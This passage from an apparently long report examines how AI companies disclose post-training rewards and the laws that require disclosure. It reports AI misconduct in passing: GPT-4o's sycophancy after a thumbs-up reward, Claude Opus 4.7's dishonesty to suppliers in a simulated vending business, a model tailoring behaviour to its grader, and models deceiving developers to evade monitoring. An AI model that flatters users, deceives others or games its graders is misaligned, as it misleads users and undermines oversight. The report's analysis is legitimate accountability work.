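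People wouldn't necessarily learn much from a better score here. The Index gives companies a sample answer that would earn the point, and it describes human feedback as a stage that "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments". That description would have fit GPT-4o both before and after OpenAI added thumbs-up clicks to the reward. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers the weight of each reward or the metrics a company uses to choose between versions.

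Another indicator covers the abilities a company deliberately optimised in post-training, and seven companies listed theirs. OpenAI pointed to a launch post describing o3 as strong at coding, mathematics and visual tasks, but the scorers gave it no point because a list of what a model does well doesn't show what its developers were aiming for. Product developers need that distinction because an ability the company trained deliberately will probably get attention in the next version, while one that appeared by accident could disappear without anyone mentioning it.

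All 13 companies earned the Index's point for publishing a change log, so the point doesn't show which logs are thorough and which are thin. At least six companies, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. Without that information, a product developer may not know whether the model they tested is the one their customers are using.

Information about commercial targets tends to come from journalists, such as those at Platformer who reported OpenAI's internal goal for daily users.

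### Finding the training choices in a system card

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is more than 240 pages long, and its section on training data and process takes up part of page 11. There, Anthropic says it used a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It mentions removing duplicates and spends most of a paragraph on the program that collects web pages. Anthropic describes post-training in one sentence, which says the aim was an assistant whose behaviour matches the constitution, and names no rewards anywhere in the section.

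Anthropic discusses the business-skills training on page 109, under the heading "External testing from Andon Labs", to explain why Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 in a simulated vending business. In two short paragraphs, the company names a focus of training, the dishonesty it contributed to, and the commercial skill that the new model lost without it. That is more useful to a product developer than everything on page 11, but someone looking for information about training would have little reason to check an account of a vending test. The training was also part of Opus 4.7, so a firm still using that model would have had to read its successor's card to learn about it.

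Anthropic discusses training in other parts of the card, such as its review of reinforcement learning transcripts, and publishes facts about training elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a separate August 2026 document, lists a section about training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

Anthropic's standard paragraph on training data has become vaguer. In the Claude 4 card, it listed data from paid contractors and from Claude users who had opted in. The equivalent paragraph for Opus 4.8 mentions neither. The next section does describe paid workers, who choose between answers and test the model's safety. But a user can't tell from the data paragraph whether Anthropic left out their conversations or counts them among the "private datasets".

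### A one-page disclosure for the GPT-4o update

A useful disclosure could fit on one page. The table below is a draft of one for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, based only on the longer account that OpenAI published a week after the rollout finished. Some entries describe how the company updates ChatGPT in general, because it gave no details for this version.

| Field | What OpenAI's account supplies | Filled? |
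|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy | Yes |
| Reward signals | Broad aims such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. A "primary reward signal" limited sycophancy, but OpenAI doesn't explain what it measured | Partly |
| Changes to the rewards | A new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with no weights from before or after | Partly |
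| Data sources | Ideal answers from people and existing models, and clicks from ChatGPT. No datasets, amounts or dates | Partly |
| Release metrics | Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. An A/B test of thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. No results in figures | Partly |
| Known side effects | Flattery, validation of doubts, encouragement of anger and impulsive acts. Memory can make sycophancy worse | Yes |
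| Tests not run | No release test for sycophancy | Yes |

OpenAI could have filled in most of this before the launch. It knew it had added a reward for thumbs-up clicks and that no release test measured sycophancy. Anyone who knew the 2023 findings of Sharma and colleagues would have been worried to see those two entries together. The entry on side effects needed some hindsight, but OpenAI could at least have written that expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off.

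Knowing how sycophantic the model was with and without the new reward would be more useful than knowing the weight on thumbs-up clicks, though that weight is the most obvious missing detail. OpenAI could report the comparison without revealing how it built either reward.

Most users won't read a table like this, but they might read a sentence when the update appears. For example, OpenAI could have written, "We trained this version partly on your thumbs-up ratings, so it may agree with you too readily."

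### Trade secrets

Companies mostly justify withholding information by saying that competitors would use it. Anthropic told the Index that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, including that details of training data could help people poison it and that details of computing and architecture could help rivals reverse-engineer its models.

These are good reasons to keep a full recipe private. A company may spend years working out which datasets to mix or how to stop a grader from being fooled, and a competitor could copy the result in a week. These reasons are much weaker for hiding that a company rewards user approval. OpenAI disclosed this about its own training after the GPT-4o update, and Han and colleagues at Meta published the exact reward weights in their experiment with heart reactions.

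IBM earned every point for data, computing and training methods, so full disclosure is possible for a commercial model. However, IBM says its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million, and it markets Granite to businesses as trustworthy. A company developing frontier models has more to protect and may gain fewer customers by being open.

Security is sometimes a weaker reason to withhold information than companies suggest. Anthropic and Google both cited it when they withheld other information, yet both described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can give this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

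### Gaming published rewards

Once people know what a company rewards, they can try to exploit it. For instance, a group of users could agree to give a thumbs-up to every answer that favours their political party. But they could try this without any disclosure, because they can already see the feedback buttons.

A bigger problem may be that the model itself could learn from a disclosure what its graders prefer, since companies pretrain on text from the web. Højmark and colleagues showed that whether their late o3 checkpoint kept a promise depended largely on what it believed about its grader. But that checkpoint had trained on many documents written for the experiment, so one page on a company's website would probably have much less effect.

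The risk depends on how much the company publishes. A model would learn little new from "We reward answers that users like", but it could learn from a grader's full instructions exactly which mistakes the grader misses. A company can publish the general statement, show the full instructions only to outside auditors, and filter both out of its future training data. However, outsiders can't point out bad incentives in rewards that the company keeps secret.

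### Documents that nobody reads

System cards have grown quickly. The one for Claude 4 had 122 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The one for Opus 4.8 is about twice as long. Few product developers will read a whole card each time they change models, and hardly any users will.

Anthropic now also publishes short summaries, which Anthropic (2026) describes as condensing a model's capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards. That list does not include rewards or training choices, so a summary could easily omit the business-skills training.

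A document can still be useful if only a few specialists read it and tell everyone else what they found. Language models can help with the reading. For the six companies that didn't submit a report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for the same information as their own team. On average, the agent found information the team didn't have on 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found on eight. It was much less helpful on data and training, where it missed information on about three indicators for every company and found almost nothing new. It also returned irrelevant material that experts had to filter out. Searching can't make up for a document that leaves out the training choices.

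### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Pressure to disclose leads companies to publish more, at least for a while. In 2024, when the Index first asked companies to write their own reports, they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Security is another example. Of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the Index had described their measures, some of them for the first time because the Index asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the size of the change.

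But seven of the nine companies that the Index scored in both 2024 and 2025 scored lower in 2025. Customers may influence openness more than rankings do. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Amazon is in the same category but scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

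This evidence concerns what companies publish, and there is far less evidence that disclosure changes how they train models. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases after users complained loudly about the GPT-4o update, so it might have made the same change without publishing an account. Anthropic found the problem with its business training and removed it before telling the public.

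Writing the disclosure before a launch might have more effect than publishing it afterwards. Someone at OpenAI filling in the "tests not run" field for GPT-4o would have had to write "sycophancy" while the expert testers were still raising doubts and the company could still delay the release.

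## What the law requires companies to disclose

Most of what companies publish about post-training is voluntary, but the European Union and California now require some disclosure. Both require companies to publish a summary of their training data, including fine-tuning data, but companies don't have to tell the public which rewards they used or which commercial metrics they used to decide on a release. The EU's AI Act comes closest, with a clause that requires companies to tell regulators what a model is "designed to optimise for".

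### The technical file for regulators

The main duties are in Article 53 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as amended to July 2026. The duties apply to providers, meaning companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market under their own name. Each provider must keep an up-to-date technical file on the model and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request.

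*Annex XI*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists the minimum contents of the file. It must describe the training data, including where the data came from, how the provider selected and filtered it, and how many data points it contains. The file must also cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

On a natural reading of this clause, a provider that rewards predicted thumbs-up clicks should disclose that. But the clause ends with "as applicable" and doesn't mention rewards, graders or weights, so a provider might write only that it optimises for helpfulness and safety. The clause also concerns what developers designed, so it doesn't require them to find out what the model learned.

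The annex is less clear about commercial metrics. If a company uses return visits as a reward, they are part of what it optimises for. If it only uses them in an A/B test to choose between finished versions, the annex doesn't settle whether that use belongs in the file. The company could argue that the choice came after training, and a regulator could reply that choosing a version is a key design choice.

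The Act sets further requirements for the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The file for a model that poses systemic risk must also describe, where applicable, its evaluations, adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. Providers of open-source models only have to write the file if the model poses systemic risk.

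The public has no right to see any of this. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the file, and authorities that obtain it must protect the trade secrets in it.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code includes a form for the technical file. The form's field on training, as reproduced by the compliance software company Dastra, repeats the words about what the model is designed to optimise for but calls for only "a general description". Signatories also promise to describe how they intend the model to behave. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, this includes the principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. A regulator could then compare the intended objective in this description with the rewards in the technical file.

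### What developers who build on a model receive

Providers must also give documentation to companies that build products on their models. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. The list does not include the clause about what the model is designed to optimise for.

However, Article 53 also requires the documentation to give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty in a simulated business looks like such a limitation. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date, so it arguably must add such a fault when it discovers one after release. It would not necessarily have to explain that business training contributed to the fault, and the duty allows it to protect trade secrets.

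These duties usually don't apply to companies that fine-tune someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such companies become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The insecure-code experiments changed how a model behaved on unrelated subjects with a tiny fraction of that amount, so compute is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning can change a model's behavior.

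### The public summary of training content

The summary of training content is the one AI Act document that anyone can read, and even open-source providers have to publish it. All providers must use a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Under the notice, the summary should cover data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The template has sections for data from users, AI feedback used in reinforcement learning, and datasets labelled by people.

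The template concentrates on data sources because it was written largely for people who want to know whether a company used their work or personal data. A provider must say whether it trained on user data, but not whether it trained the model to imitate users' messages, rewarded answers they liked or used their complaints to find faults. The template has no field for rewards or release metrics.

It also leaves out the data proportions that determine many side effects. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They give the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text, used in training.

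Fine-tuning datasets will rarely reach that size. Suppose a company trained on public datasets in the same proportions as Olmo 3, with 6 trillion tokens for pretraining and 2.3 million fine-tuning examples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the examples would total 23 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the training data. A dataset like coconot, which led Tülu 3 to deny true inventions, would be a small part of them. The company could cover all the examples in a general description.

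In the user data section of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers "No" to whether it trained the model on interactions with "the AI model", then "Yes" to whether it used data from its other products, and names ChatGPT and Codex. The first answer presumably means that GPT-6 Astra had no users before its release, but someone who stopped reading there could wrongly conclude that OpenAI used no user data. The summary doesn't mention thumbs-up clicks, so it doesn't show whether those clicks were part of the reward.

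OpenAI discloses that it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and that experienced professionals created examples of office work. Those details could help a researcher looking for behaviors passed from one model to another. But they are too general for tracing a particular fault, since OpenAI gives no amounts and describes the purposes only in terms such as "reasoning", "coding" and "safety".

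The summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Under the template, providers must update it when additional training data makes it out of date, normally every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Changing the weight of an existing reward adds no data, so a company could make an assistant much more flattering without having to update its summary.

### Enforcement of the AI Act

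These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. GPT-4o was one of these models, and OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT well before that deadline.

The EU did postpone other parts of the Act. The new dates are December 2027 for high-risk AI systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

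According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers may do more to make companies disclose how they design rewards than the wording of the annex does, because the Commission can follow up a vague answer with a more specific question.

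In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. GRIP, a compliance news service, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and developers who build on these models.

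Compliance with the duty to publish training-content summaries improved as enforcement approached. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39. Two of the first study's three researchers work at the lab, which mostly graded these summaries C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

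Those grades are the researchers' reading of the Act, not rulings by the AI Office, but some of the gaps are easy to check. The template requires a list of the websites that supplied the most scraped content, and the lab found that no provider had named specific sites. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published a month later, lists categories such as "legal and government resources" instead. The lab also struggled to find the documents, some of which were on separate pages from the rest of the model's documentation. Companies that leave out information the template requires seem unlikely to voluntarily disclose the rewards they use in training.

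### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. They have to identify the datasets' sources or owners and explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose. They must also disclose, among other things, how they cleaned or changed the data, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they used synthetic data.

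The statute defines training to include fine-tuning, and the duty extends to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may have to publish a summary in California even if it would not count as a provider in the EU. Developers must also provide documentation for each substantial modification, including retraining that materially changes how the system performs. An update like the one to GPT-4o could qualify. But the summary would describe data, so the company might list "user feedback" without explaining that it rewarded the model for approval.

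xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The dispute concerned information about datasets, and a law that required companies to publish reward weights would probably face the same objections.

SB 53, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By the time they release a new model, developers must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

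The law counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but it doesn't require developers to say what the reinforcement learning rewarded. Its definition of catastrophic risk centres on events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so flattery and lies to suppliers fall well below that level.

SB 53 could still expose some dangerous learned objectives. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Because the duty covers what a model did, developers can report only behaviour they have noticed.

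### The Federal Trade Commission's questions about engagement

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children, before and after release.

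The FTC's questions address the choices behind GPT-4o's flattery much more directly than a list of datasets does. If a company releases whichever version of a model brings people back most often, an honest account of how it makes money from engagement should reveal that. However, the orders applied to only seven companies and required them to give their answers to the FTC, not to their users.

The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency has no deadline for publishing what it learns, so a report could come out after an AI company has replaced its models many times. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff didn't publish a report until September 2024.

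California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to suggest a break by default at least every three hours to users the operator knows are children. From July 2027, companies will also have to report annually on their referrals to crisis services, but they will not have to disclose how long people spend talking to their chatbots or whether the chatbots are trained to prolong conversations.

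### The EU rule for recommender systems

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires social networks and other online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms, in plain language. These include the most significant criteria for choosing what people see and the reasons for their relative importance. A video site that ranks clips mainly by how long it expects someone to watch should disclose that.

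A similar rule for assistants would require a company that rewards predicted thumbs-up clicks to disclose this and explain why those clicks matter more or less than accuracy. The company would not have to publish the exact weights. The disclosure would be most useful if it also covered the metrics the company uses to choose between versions of the assistant.

Article 27 doesn't generally apply to private conversations with an assistant. It covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public, and an answer to one person isn't public. An assistant's app could be covered if it added a public feed of users' posts and recommended some of them. Even then, the article would require the company to explain how the feed recommends posts, not how the model that answers questions was trained.

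OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search in 2025, well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. Designated companies have to assess the risks of their algorithms and explain to regulators how those algorithms work. But designation alone would not entitle ChatGPT's users to the explanation of recommender systems required by Article 27, because that article applies only to online platforms, which the Act treats separately from search engines.

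The table lists the main duties.

| Provision | What companies must disclose | To whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Training data and methods, and what the model is designed to optimise for | AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Capabilities, limitations, and the origin and curation of training data | Developers who build on the model | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
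| AI Act, public summary | Sources of data from all training stages | Everyone | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets, including fine-tuning data | Everyone | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Intended uses; for large developers, also catastrophic-risk frameworks and assessments | Everyone | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
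| FTC orders | How seven companies profit from engagement and test for harm | FTC | September 2025, as a single inquiry |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters of recommender systems, but not of private chats | Users of online platforms | February 2024 for most platforms |
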